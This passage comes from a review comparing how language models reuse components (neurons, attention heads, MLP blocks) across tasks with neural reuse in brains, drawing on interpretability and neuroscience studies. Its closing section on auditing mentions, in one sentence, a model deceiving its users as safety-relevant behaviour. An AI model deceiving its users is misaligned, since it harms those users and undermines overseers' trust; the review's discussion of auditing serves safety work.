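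Model size is a less convincing explanation, because the separation does not increase with size among the six larger models. Overlap is 3.5 times as high within domains as across them in both the smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the ratio is slightly higher in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 72-billion-parameter one. Task-specific neurons also do not require a large model, since Li and Subramani found them in models with at most about four billion parameters.

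It is less clear whether such small models have the same broad domains. Li and Subramani's tasks include addition and evaluating "true" and "false" expressions, which Han and colleagues would both class as formal reasoning. But the only pair Li and Subramani single out for its neuron overlap is the two sets of science questions. Han and colleagues tested no model between GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and their 24-billion-parameter model, so their results can't show at what size the domains appear.

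Minimal pairs might also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a neuron has an activation of 3 for both "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", its attribution score is zero, even if the model could not add without it. Neurons that help process any text are therefore likely to be missing from every list.

This cancellation should affect components less than neurons. An MLP block can score highly even if only some of its neurons respond differently to the two inputs, and ablating the block removes the rest too. This is a plausible partial explanation for why components look general and neurons look specific, but neither study tested it by selecting neurons without minimal pairs.

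The main ablation by Han and colleagues has the same limitation, because swapping in activations from the other input preserves whatever both inputs need. They therefore repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B by setting the neurons to zero or to their average. The drop within formal reasoning shrank from 33 points to between 6 and 8, but the drops across domains were smaller, at most 1.3 points. The selected neurons therefore seem to matter mainly for their own domain. But Han and colleagues still selected them using minimal pairs, so the experiment can't show how much the tasks share among the remaining 99.9% of neurons.

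The kind of contrast used to select "language" units may also explain why ablating them has such different effects. Ablation disabled every task given in words in the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, but lowered accuracy on reasoning by less than half a point in the study by Han and colleagues. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units that distinguish sentences from meaningless strings, while Han and colleagues used minimal pairs to select neurons that distinguish, for example, a singular noun from a plural one. Both versions of a word problem in a minimal pair need general language processing, so comparing them would mostly cancel it out. The separation that Han and colleagues found therefore doesn't mean that a model can reason about a written problem without processing its language.

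Researchers can so far only guess why MLP blocks are shared while their most important neurons are fairly specific. Li and Subramani suggest superposition and general-purpose processing as reasons for the sharing, but did not test either. Han and colleagues suggest that separate groups of neurons reduce interference. For example, predicting the end of a detective novel may require reasoning about motives, logic and the path of a bullet at once. If the same neurons did all of this, their signals could get mixed up, and training that improved one ability could damage another. Han and colleagues did not test this either. One possible test would be to train models on texts that need only one kind of reasoning at a time.

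## Does a shared part do the same job in every task?

Two tasks may share a part but differ in what that part attends to, what it adds to the residual stream, or how later parts respond to it. Mohapatra and Bassett studied these possibilities by changing a model's task while keeping the facts in its prompt the same. They took the idea from neuroscience, where the same brain regions take part in many tasks but work with different regions depending on the task.

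### Same facts, different instructions

Each prompt describes a small graph with three possible connections (A to B, B to C and A to C) and states which are present. The points have invented names, such as "Pibepaka". Under one instruction, the model must determine whether A–B and B–C are both present, which would make a path from A to C through B. Under the other, it must determine whether the direct connection A–C is present. The researchers compared the tasks on graphs for which the two instructions require opposite answers.

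One study examined Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Falcon-H1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each model, it tracked three attention heads at increasing depth and the residual stream at a later layer. It measured how much these parts influenced one another and how much each mattered for the answer.

Influence is the response of a later part to a nudge in an earlier one. The researchers shifted a head's output by two standard deviations in either direction along a line that separates the two tasks, and measured how far the later part moved:

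influence = (later part after the positive nudge − later part after the negative nudge) / 4

The two nudges are four standard deviations apart, so an influence of 0.05 means that nudging the earlier part by one standard deviation moves the later part by 0.05 of its own standard deviation. Everything between the two parts runs normally, so influence includes indirect effects.

Importance is the loss when a part's output gives way to its average over other prompts:

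importance = (right logit − wrong logit, intact) − (right logit − wrong logit, with the average)

The pattern of influence changed with the instruction in all five models. In the smaller Falcon model, when the question changed from the path to the direct connection, the earliest head's influence on the last head rose from 0.011 to 0.024, and its influence on the later residual stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035. In the other four models, the largest changes involved the middle head. In Gemma and Llama, for example, this head had more influence on the last head when the question was about the direct connection.

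Mohapatra and Bassett also measured the angle between each model's patterns for the two tasks, and report that influence changes more between tasks than importance. This result is less convincing, because the residual stream makes up at least 97.8% of the importance pattern (by squared length) and so hides any changes among the heads. When they compared only the heads, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

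### Switching the task inside the model

The steering experiment described earlier switched Gemma and Qwen between reading the first fact and reading the second. In each model, the edit at layer 12 changed the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts call for opposite answers. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

This let the researchers compare the same heads on the same written prompt. They measured how much a head's output changes when one fact goes from absent to present. After the edit, Gemma's last head was about as responsive as before, but to a different fact. Its mean squared response to the first fact fell from 16.4 to 0.14, while its response to the second rose from 0.21 to 16.7.

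The researchers repeated the measurement on all 672 heads in Gemma and all 1,600 in Qwen, and the result did not depend on their choice of three heads. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch from one fact to the other, the median head in the last third of the layers after the edit scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

Whether the heads' job changed depends on how we define it. It changed completely if the job is to carry the first fact, but if the job is to carry whichever fact the task requires, it stayed the same and only the input changed. It would be stronger evidence of a changed job if later parts of the model responded differently to the same output from the heads. Two further experiments are relevant to this.

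In one experiment, the researchers nudged the middle head, recorded how the last head responded, and summarised the relationship as a linear map. They made two maps for each prompt, one with the edit and one without it. Then they changed a fact in the middle head's output and used the maps to predict the last head's response. In Gemma, the map for the current task state had a squared error 53.6% lower than the average of the two maps, compared with 5.0% lower in Qwen.

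The gain in Qwen may be small because a linear map works poorly in that model. Even the matching map's error is only 19% lower than the error from predicting no response, compared with 82% lower in Gemma. Each map comes from the prompt it is tested on, so the experiment does not show that a map from one prompt would work on another.

The other experiment used versions of Gemma and Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned on graph tasks. The models had to say whether two connections were both present, so one connection could affect the answer only if the other was present. The researchers added the same change to the middle head whether or not the other connection was present. The last head's mean squared response was 1.4 times as large in Gemma and 1.5 times as large in Qwen when the first connection could affect the answer. This is direct evidence that the same output can have different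 effects downstream, although the prompts differed in a fact rather than in the instruction. In Gemma, the effect held for only one of the two connections after the researchers subtracted the effect of random changes.

The experiments on influence and prediction cover only three heads per model. Restoring the middle or last head's pre-edit output undid just 0.6% to 1.6% of the switch in the answer, so most of the switch must run through other parts. The tasks are also artificial, with three connections between invented names and a choice of two answers. It is an open question whether roles change as much when a model summarises a document or writes code.

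### Heads that name the task

Lexical task heads are a more natural example. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* defines them by translating a head's output into words from the model's vocabulary. The definition is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words matches a list of terms for the task in at least 10% of prompts. For "The capital city of Japan is", the output of head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translates to "cities", which describes the task. Other heads, called retrieval heads, supply the answer, "Tokyo".

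The 73% overlap mentioned earlier is between prompts that give an instruction like this one and prompts that give examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The shared heads also give much the same output in both styles. The researchers averaged the heads' activations over prompts of one style, scaled them up and patched them into prompts such as "Japan:", which do not specify a task. Activations from the two styles raised accuracy by similar amounts. Activations from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, although related tasks share some of these heads.

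The same head often gives different outputs in different tasks. When the prompt asks which company makes a product, the output of head 25 translates to "companies". The output of another head, in layer 9, translates to "Python" or "JavaScript" depending on the programming language. Labeling head 25 "the cities head" would be wrong for many tasks, but "names the kind of answer the prompt calls for" would fit both its "cities" and "companies" outputs.

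When the researchers strengthened the lexical task heads on prompts the model had failed, more retrieval heads produced the right answer. But the lexical task heads account for 10% to 90% of performance depending on the task, so in some tasks they are only a small part of the mechanism.

### Heads that help one task and hinder another

A head's contribution can even change sign. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* gave three small Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as whether the numbers add up to more than 7. The models then had to label a fifth pair. Some heads supported the right label, and others, which the study calls cancellers, opposed it. Ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every combination of model and rule type, though accuracy started at only 55% to 61%, not far above guessing.

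In Pythia-410M, the study then ablated a group of six cancellers on two word tasks. The group still opposed the right answer when the model had to name a capital. But on antonyms, ablating the group lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so the heads were helping. These results are not fully comparable with those from the number tasks, because the study measured the right label against the wrong one in the number tasks but only the right answer's logit in the word tasks. That logit could fall along with the logits of other words.

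Opposing contributions can also hide reuse. On one type of rule, ablating the supporting heads in Pythia-410M lowered the model's preference for the right label by 0.25, and ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Ablating both together had almost no effect, so a researcher who ran only that test could wrongly conclude that the task does not use these heads.

### A common core that varies with the relation

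Conversely, heads that look specific to one task may belong to a common mechanism. One possible example is contextual entrainment, in which a model becomes more likely to output a word because it appeared earlier in the prompt. For instance, a model is more likely to complete "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo" if the prompt begins with "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* tested Llama-3.1-8B on 19 relations in four families, including country and capital, object and colour, and part and whole. For each relation, the researchers searched for the 80 heads whose ablation best restored the model's preference for the right answer over the distracting one. They also ran a single search on all the relations together.

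The general set shares an average of 33 of its 80 heads with the set for a single relation, compared with about six expected by chance. The study also emphasises that 75 of the 80 general heads appear in at least one single-relation set, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because 19 random sets of 80 heads would include about 63 of them.

Ablation helps clarify what the overlap means. On a scale where 1 means that ablation exactly undoes the harm from the distracting sentence, ablating the general set of heads scored 1.46 on average and ablating the set for the relation itself scored 1.40. Ablating heads that rarely appeared in the single-relation searches scored only 0.08. The researchers also divided the heads into a general group, a group for each family of relations and a group for each single relation. Ablating the general group shifted the preference for the right answer by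 about 2.9 logits, compared with about 1.0 for the family groups and 1.2 for the single-relation groups.

These results are consistent with a shared core whose effect varies with the type of relation. But they do not show that the core does the same job each time, because ablation does not reveal how the heads make the model favour the repeated word. The scores above 1 also suggest that ablating these heads does more than remove the effect of the distracting sentence.

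### Heads with several functions

A general enough description might cover all the roles of a lexical task head, but some heads seem to have functions with little in common. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a series, such as a number or a month. The same head also copies earlier tokens, promotes numbers greater than an earlier one and completes acronyms. Continuing a series and finding a greater number are plausibly related, but completing an acronym is a different kind of task.

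Attention heads that do more than one job may be the norm in small models. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most closely associated with each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. This estimate depends on human judgements of what the features mean, so the researchers checked one head by ablation. It mattered more than any other head in layer 10 both for repeating a digit from earlier in the text and for completing web addresses.

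In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) looked for each attention head's functions in its weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which tokens a head would promote if it attended to that token. They compared the results with 20 operations in four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as copying. A head counted as performing an operation if the right output ranked near the top for at least 15% of test pairs. In Pythia-12B, ablating the heads for turning a country into its capital reduced accuracy on that task from 97% to zero but left accuracy on control tasks at about 90%, so the method finds heads that matter for the task.

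Among the heads with at least one of these operations, 38% had operations from more than one category in GPT-2 XL, compared with 20% in Pythia-12B and 11% in Llama-3.1-70B. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), instead argues that larger models pack more functions into each head. The counts are only weak evidence against this, because a head in a large model may have many functions outside the 20 that Elhelo and Geva tested. Also, the weights show only what a head could do. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between heads' weight-based scores for finding a word's last letter and their outputs fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the rest of the sentence. A head may therefore switch operations depending on context.

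A part that serves several tasks can have related functions in them. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports attention heads in EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 that can improve translation in different languages and for different grammatical problems. It suggests that these heads' outputs share something useful for all of these tasks.

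If a head does combine separate functions, we might be able to separate them by looking at smaller units. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) applied singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into independent directions, to a mover head from the name circuit in GPT-2 small. One direction distinguishes names from actions. Another responds to names, especially when they first appear, and a third responds almost only to the first token. Ahmad and colleagues interpreted these directions from the tokens that activate them, and acknowledge that this does not establish what each one causes. Because the directions come from a single task, they show that one head can combine several computations, but not that different tasks use different computations.

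### When to call it the same mechanism

A part does the same job in two tasks if it meets three conditions, each of which researchers can test:

- **It attends to the same inputs.** Changing one piece of the prompt at a time should change the part's output in the same way in both tasks.
- **It writes the same output.** Patching its output from one task into the other should work about as well as patching from another prompt for the same task, and better than patching from a control task.
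- **The output has the same effect downstream.** An identical change to the output should produce a similar response in later parts.

A part can meet one condition without meeting the others. In the Colored Objects task, the inhibition heads are active but unhelpful, yet they have the expected downstream effect when researchers control where they attend. Lexical task heads write much the same output for instructions and examples, but their inputs must differ, since only an instruction states the task explicitly. The evidence for the core behind contextual entrainment concerns its effect on the final answer, not what its heads attend to or write.

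Whether a head counts as doing the same job in different tasks also depends on how broadly the job is described. Researchers can make almost any head qualify by choosing a broad enough description after seeing the results. They should instead fix the description first and use it to predict what the head will attend to, write and affect in a task they have not examined.

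## How does reuse in brains compare?

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain reuses the same areas across different tasks. In 1861, the French physician Paul Broca announced that the left frontal lobe was responsible for speech. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the area named after him works only on language or on many kinds of task. According to the theory of neural reuse, it works on many, and some of the evidence for the theory closely resembles findings from language models.

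### Reuse and recycling

*Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) describes how circuits can gain extra uses during evolution or normal development. Unlike plasticity as it is usually understood, this doesn't require a prior injury or loss. The circuit itself may hardly change, because a new use may need only new connections to other parts of the brain.

Neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's theory of neuronal recycling concerns a narrower case, cultural inventions such as reading and arithmetic. People have been reading for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for evolution to have produced a circuit for it, so anyone who learns to read must adapt an existing one. Dehaene and Cohen, quoted in *A cultural side effect*, call such a circuit a "neuronal niche". It has to be close enough to the new function and plastic enough to change.

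Reading uses a part of the visual system that also recognises objects and faces. *From Action to Cognition* describes a study that compared people with different degrees of literacy. Faces activated both sides of this area about equally in people who could not read, but activated the right side more in people who could, apparently because reading had taken over some of the tissue on the left.

The theories therefore differ over what happens to the old function. In Anderson's account, a circuit keeps its old function and also combines with new circuits, while in Dehaene's, the old and new functions compete for the same tissue. The theories may differ only in degree. *The reading brain* presents Dehaene's recycling hypothesis as the strong claim that reading displaces a region's other functions, but points out that people do not lose those functions when they learn to read. It is an open question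 where in the brain the displaced functions go.

### Shared regions, different connections

Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, contrast reuse with two other views, using an imaginary brain with six circuits and two tasks. In a modular brain, each task has its own circuits, with perhaps one in common. In a holistic brain, both tasks use all six, and only the pattern of activity differs. In a brain built on reuse, the tasks share many circuits but connect them differently. The three views make different predictions about any two kinds of task:

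| View | Shared regions | Shared connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Few | Few |
| Holistic | Many | Many |
| Reuse | Many | Few |

The researchers tested these predictions on published studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They began with 1,138 tasks in 11 domains, including vision, emotion, reasoning and the meaning of words. When they divided the brain into 78 large regions, on average each region was active in 95 tasks across nine of the 11 domains.

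They then divided the brain into 1,054 small regions and kept the 595 that were active in at least five experiments. Each of these was active in about ten experiments, across five domains. Smaller regions therefore look more specialised, but part of the drop in domains comes from having fewer experiments per region. If all 11 domains were equally common, ten experiments chosen at random would cover only about seven of them.

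To compare connections, the researchers counted two regions as connected within a domain if they were active in the same tasks more often than their separate rates of activity would predict. They measured the overlap between the networks for two domains with the Dice coefficient, a close relative of the Jaccard index:

D = 2 × number of shared parts / (parts in one network + parts in the other)

The average overlap between domains was 0.60 for regions, compared with 0.50 for random networks of the same size. For connections it was 0.09, compared with 0.14 for the random networks. (The corresponding Jaccard indices are roughly 0.43 and 0.33 for regions, and 0.05 and 0.08 for connections.) Regions overlap somewhat more than chance and connections somewhat less, which fits reuse better than either alternative. The result for connections is more striking because errors in detecting connections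 would move the overlap towards chance, not below it.

Anderson and Penner-Wilger also tried to work out what one shared region does, a small patch of the left precentral gyrus, near the back of the frontal lobe. It is active both when people distinguish their fingers and when they think about numbers. The researchers searched 2,603 imaging studies and found 80 tasks that activate it, of which 60 were cognitive, 11 involved action, 7 involved perception and 2 involved emotion. Many of these tasks required people to keep things in order, suppress a response or list members of a category. The researchers propose that the patch works like an array of pointers, an ordered set of slots that each hold the location of some information rather than the information itself.

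This has the same weakness as a broad description of an attention head, because they chose it after seeing the tasks it had to fit. They offer some separate evidence that people find it harder to tell neighbouring fingers apart than distant ones, and harder to compare 3 with 4 than 1 with 9, as might happen if both tasks used one ordered structure. But such effects are probably common in sensory systems, so the similarity is only suggestive.

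If circuits do serve many functions, then the more functions a circuit has, the harder it should be to change without affecting several of them. Anderson and Penner-Wilger call this "burden", a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. They expect a heavy burden to make some later skills harder to learn, but present this mainly as a prediction.

### The objection from individual brains

Combining results from different people can make two specialised brain areas look like one shared area. The location of each function varies from person to person, so one person's language area may fall in the same place on a standard brain map as another person's area for solving difficult problems. That place then seems to serve both functions. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, recommend first finding the relevant areas in each person, using a short task such as reading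 sentences and lists of invented words, and then testing what else those areas respond to.

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, used this method on 40 people. In at least 90% of them, Broca's area contained one set of voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures) that responded more to sentences than to invented words. An adjacent set responded more to the invented words, which were harder to remember.

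The researchers then gave smaller groups six further tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and suppressing a habitual response. The language voxels responded little to most of these, while the neighbouring voxels generally responded more to the harder version of each task. In the rear part of Broca's area, however, the language voxels also responded more to the harder versions of a verbal memory task and one of the suppression tasks.

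Each set of voxels is part of a larger network. The language network lies mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The multiple-demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, is active during many kinds of difficult tasks. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) tested how stable these networks are when the task changes but the type of material stays the same. They scanned 52 people reading sentences and lists of invented words. Each person completed up to five of six conditions. In some conditions people only pressed a button at the end, and in others they recognised a word, answered a question about the content or judged whether the content was positive.

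For each condition, Gao and colleagues selected the 10% of voxels in each language area that responded most strongly to sentences relative to invented words. Within one person, the selections from two different conditions had a Dice overlap of 0.50, not far below the 0.59 for two scans of the same condition. Between two people in the same condition, the overlap was only 0.13, and choosing 10% of the voxels at random would give 0.10. The exact location of one person's language voxels therefore barely predicts the location of another's, which strongly supports the objection to pooling.

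The multiple-demand network, by contrast, responded more when people had to do something with the sentences, and more in conditions where they made more mistakes. Most participants also did a demanding task without language, remembering locations on a grid. The language areas were selective for language compared with this task.

Other studies suggest that the language network contributes little to tasks that don't involve language. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* reports that the language network does not respond consistently when people read code, even though code has symbols and a grammar. According to *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks*, damage to the language network impairs language but not other abilities.

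The objection also applies to the changing connections that Anderson's theory predicts. Bulut (2023), in *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing*, pooled published studies and found that Broca's area is active together with left frontal and temporal areas in language, but with a network resembling the multiple-demand network in functions that language shares with other domains. This could be one region changing its connections, but it could equally be two neighbouring patches with fixed connections, as the scans of individuals suggest. Anderson and Penner-Wilger's data on connections could be interpreted the same way.

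### The reply

Defenders of reuse accept that some brain regions divide into specialised parts. In *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, de Wit and Matheson (2022) argue that studying the brain at a finer resolution reduces the reuse found but never eliminates it. They note that even single neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* can serve sensory or motor functions depending on the context. They also cite an experiment in which sighted people wore blindfolds and trained intensively in braille for five days. Magnetic stimulation then revealed that their visual cortex had become causally involved in touch. These examples show that fine-grained reuse exists, but not how common it is in the human brain.

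The language network is also a small exception. Wolna and colleagues searched the brains of 772 people and found that language-selective areas, including many outside the usual network, occupy less than 5% of the grey matter. The multiple-demand network is a better place to look for reuse, but researchers disagree about whether its individual voxels are general-purpose.

Jackson and Woolgar (2018), in *Adaptive coding in the human brain*, asked 26 people to judge the angle of a spike on one set of objects and the width of a rounded part on another. For each task, they identified the 10% of voxels that contributed most to distinguishing the two possible answers. In the multiple-demand network, the voxels selected for the two tasks overlapped more than chance would predict, while in visual cortex the tasks depended on distinct voxels. The signal was weak, since a classifier identified the relevant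 feature from multiple-demand activity only 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tamber-Rosenau, Newton and Marois (2024), in *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex*, instead found that the multiple-demand network consisted largely of specialised groups of voxels lying close together. The network as a whole would then be flexible because it contains many specialised groups. The tasks they compared differed in the mental process required, the kind of information remembered (shapes or locations), or the senses and movements involved.

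These results do not strictly conflict, because overlap can exceed chance even when most of the voxels differ. Neither study can determine what single neurons do, because one voxel contains hundreds of thousands of them. The human imaging suggests that Anderson and Penner-Wilger's figures overstate reuse, but also that the brain is unlikely to be strictly modular.

### Recordings from neurons

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, recorded individual neurons while two monkeys switched between three tasks. On each trial, the monkeys saw a coloured shape and answered by looking at one of four targets. In the shape task, they looked to the upper left or lower right depending on the shape. In the first colour task, they used the same two targets to report whether the colour was closer to red or green. In the second colour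 task, they reported this using the upper right and lower left targets. The two colour tasks therefore required the same judgement, while the shape task shared its eye movements with the first colour task.

The researchers trained classifiers to read the colour from the neurons' activity in one colour task and tested them on the other. If a classifier still works on the other task, it must rely on a pattern of activity common to both, which the researchers call a shared subspace. Like a feature in a language model, a shared subspace is a direction in the activity of many neurons rather than a single neuron.

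In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a front part of the brain involved in planning and control, a colour classifier trained on either task also worked on the other. In three other cortical regions, colour classifiers worked less well across tasks, and the shared information appeared later. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, they did not work across tasks at all, although colour could be decoded there within each task. Classifiers for the direction of the eye movement worked across tasks in all five regions, which is less surprising because the movements were identical.

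Some of the difference between regions may come from the number of neurons recorded, which ranged from 480 in prefrontal cortex to 64 in parietal cortex. Sample size is unlikely to explain the result in the striatum, where 149 neurons were enough to detect both colour within a task and a shared code for movement.

The prefrontal code for colour also seemed to feed different responses depending on the task. In the colour task with the upper-left and lower-right targets, the strength of the shared colour signal predicted the later movement signal for those targets, but not for the other two. The monkeys had to work out the current task from their rewards, without a cue. As they learned that colour now mattered instead of shape, the shared colour classifier's accuracy rose from 64% to 69%, while the shape classifier's fell from 53% to 49%. The brain apparently reduced interference between the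 tasks by strengthening the relevant code and weakening the irrelevant one.

Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that shared codes help an animal apply what it has learned to a new task but increase interference. Separate codes reduce interference but make this transfer harder. A brain with shared codes in some regions and separate ones in others might get some of both benefits. The researchers did not test whether sharing speeds up learning. Like a probe in a language model, a classifier shows only that information is present in the same form, so the evidence that the monkeys' brains use the shared code is correlational.

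Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, found a neural code in mice that carries over between different kinds of information. The mice heard two tones separated by a one-second delay and, after another delay, had to lick a spout if the tones matched. They therefore had to remember a tone during the first delay and a planned response during the second. A classifier trained on activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to distinguish high from low tones during the first delay could also predict, from activity during the second, whether the mouse was about to lick. The mice performed better when the codes for the tone and the response were more closely aligned.

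The researchers interpret this as a general memory mechanism that works regardless of what it stores. But the overlap may partly reflect a learned association between low tones and rewards, because the code for a low tone matched the code for licking, and early in training a low second tone had always meant that the mouse should lick. The reuse also occurred at different moments of one task rather than across tasks. When the same mice listened to the tones without having to respond, the code for tones carried over but the memory code did not.

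### Shared dynamics in artificial networks

Small artificial networks can show how one set of connections might do several tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 tasks similar to those neuroscientists give to animals. The networks were recurrent, meaning their units feed activity back to one another over time. In one task, the network had to remember a direction on a circle and then respond in that direction, while a related task required it to respond in the opposite direction.

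The researchers looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. Without noise, these are the solutions of

h = σ(W·h + V·u + b)

Here h is the activity of all the units, u is the input, W is the weights of the connections between units, and V is the weights of the connections from the input. b is a constant for each unit, and σ is a function that keeps activity positive in most of their networks. The input includes a signal that specifies the task, so changing the task can move the fixed points even though the weights stay the same.

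To remember a direction, the networks used a ring of fixed points, with each place on the ring standing for a different direction. Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable structure of this kind a dynamical motif. They tested whether two tasks shared a motif by changing the task signal gradually from one to the other. For the two memory tasks, the ring persisted throughout. For a pair of tasks with less in common, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place, so the network seemed to be using separate motifs. (A different path between the two signals might still have revealed a connection.)

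Silencing groups of units gave causal evidence. For example, silencing a group that was highly active in delayed responses harmed only the tasks that required a delayed response. In recurrent networks that Osako and colleagues trained to reproduce the activity of their mice, silencing the units that corresponded to the memory neurons similarly impaired performance during the delays but not while the tones were playing.

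### Similarities with language models

In both brains and language models, large parts look general and smaller ones look more specialised. Li and Subramani's circuits were far more specific when made of neurons than when made of whole components. Similarly, Broca's area divides into two kinds of voxels. However, the units are not equivalent, because a voxel, though small for a brain scanner, contains more neurons than many of the language models in those experiments.

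The trend towards specialisation does not always extend to single neurons. Tafazoli and colleagues found neurons in all five regions that responded to several aspects of the task at once. In the mice, by contrast, neurons fell into groups with different roles. The artificial networks may help explain why results vary. Driscoll and colleagues found that the groups lined up with individual units when activity could not be negative. When activity could be negative, similar groups were present but spread across the units, so a search for specialised units would have missed them. Language models can likewise have specialised features without specialised neurons.

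Brains and language models also both connect shared parts differently for different tasks. Hanna and colleagues' circuits all contained the same MLP blocks but shared few connections. In Merullo and colleagues' circuits for names and colours, the shared heads work with different intermediate heads in each circuit. Mohapatra and Bassett found that the same heads influence one another differently when the instruction changes.

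Two tasks in a language model usually share more connections than chance would predict, while two domains in Anderson and Penner-Wilger's brain data share fewer. This comparison is weak because the two kinds of connection are very different. A connection in the brain data means that two regions tend to be active together, whereas in a language model it is a path along which one component directly affects another. Tafazoli and colleagues' finding that the same colour code precedes different movement codes is a closer parallel, but it comes from only three tasks.

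Language models also resemble brains in grouping tasks by domain, though this is partly because Han and colleagues chose their four domains to match human brain networks. Language tasks grouped separately from formal reasoning tasks, which included computer code, much as the language network in people responds little to code. There is less evidence that language models have anything like the multiple-demand network. AlKhamissi and colleagues found causal evidence of units specialised for demanding problems in only a minority of models.

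The physical arrangement also differs. The language network occupies distinct patches of tissue, while in Han and colleagues' study the neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same layers. Position also matters much less in a transformer than in a brain. Components communicate through the residual stream, so two neurons at opposite ends of an MLP block can work together as easily as two neighbours.

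### Limits of the comparison

According to the theory of neural reuse, an established brain circuit later acquires a new use. Anderson and Penner-Wilger acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of individual development in their data, but in either case the circuit existed before its new use. A language model, by contrast, learns grammar, arithmetic and code from a mixture of texts, and gradient descent adjusts the same weights to reduce the error on all of them. A part of the model may therefore have several uses from the start, with no original use that came before the others.

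Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour. This is closer to the displacement in neuronal recycling than to Anderson's theory, in which the old use survives. Researchers can follow such changes by comparing copies of a model saved at different points in training. They could use the same copies to test another of Anderson and Penner-Wilger's predictions, that later abilities use more parts and more widely scattered ones. Anderson and Penner-Wilger report that in people, language uses more circuits, over a wider area, than vision or attention.

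Brains and transformers also differ in when they can reuse a part. A brain region can do one job and then another a second later, as the medial prefrontal cortex of the mice seems to do. A standard transformer runs each layer once for each token, in a fixed order. A head therefore cannot use information that becomes available only in a later layer, which may be the problem with GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads in the colour task. A model that needs the same operation in both an early and a late layer may have to learn it twice.

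A common explanation for reuse in brains is that it saves energy. De Wit and Matheson note that neural tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, and Anderson and Penner-Wilger argue that an efficient organism should redeploy existing circuits when it can. A standard transformer saves no energy at run time by using the same head for two tasks, because it computes every head and every MLP block for each token anyway. Training could still favour sharing because the model has a limited number of weights.

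Reuse does not seem to require a shortage of units, however. Driscoll and colleagues trained recurrent networks nearly ten times larger, without noise, and these still shared motifs between related tasks. The researchers' usual training method penalised large weights and high activity, which may have favoured sharing even when the networks had units to spare.

The largest difference is in the quality of the evidence. Brain imaging shows that a region is active during a task, but not whether the task needs it. Researchers can check this in language models, and activity is often a poor guide to which units a task needs, as Jamaa and colleagues found when they ablated the most active ones. A map of shared brain activity like Anderson and Penner-Wilger's could be misleading in the same way.

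Neuroscientists can intervene too, but less precisely. Stimulating the brain can disrupt both finger recognition and number tasks, which supports the idea of a shared circuit, but the stimulation may instead be disrupting two separate circuits that lie close together. Osako and colleagues used light to suppress excitatory neurons in either of the two brain regions they studied for 0.3 seconds at a time, which impaired the mice at almost every stage of the task. They could silence the separate groups of neurons only in their artificial networks. In a language model, a researcher can replace the output of one attention head, keep everything else the same and repeat the experiment on an identical prompt.

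Damage to the language network can leave a person's other abilities intact, and doctors can confirm this by testing the person with pictures, puzzles or gestures. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not use the same check after ablating a model's language units, because a model that takes only text has no other way to receive a task.

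## Does reuse make a model easier to audit?

An audit here means examining a model before or between uses to find out how it produces behaviour that matters for safety, such as deceiving its users. Auditors can learn a lot just by talking to a model, but whether the model reuses mechanisms matters when they also want to explain what happens inside it.

### The cost of explaining fifty tasks

If a model used a separate mechanism for every task, an auditor who explained one mechanism would learn nothing about the others. Merullo and colleagues call this the most pessimistic case.

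Reuse could reduce the number of parts an auditor has to explain. Suppose an auditor wants to understand 50 tasks, and the model uses 30 parts for each. If the tasks share no parts, the auditor has to explain 50 × 30 = 1,500 parts. If instead 24 of the 30 parts in each task come from a shared set of 60, and the other six are used only for that task, the auditor has to explain 60 + 50 × 6 = 360 parts, less than a quarter as many.

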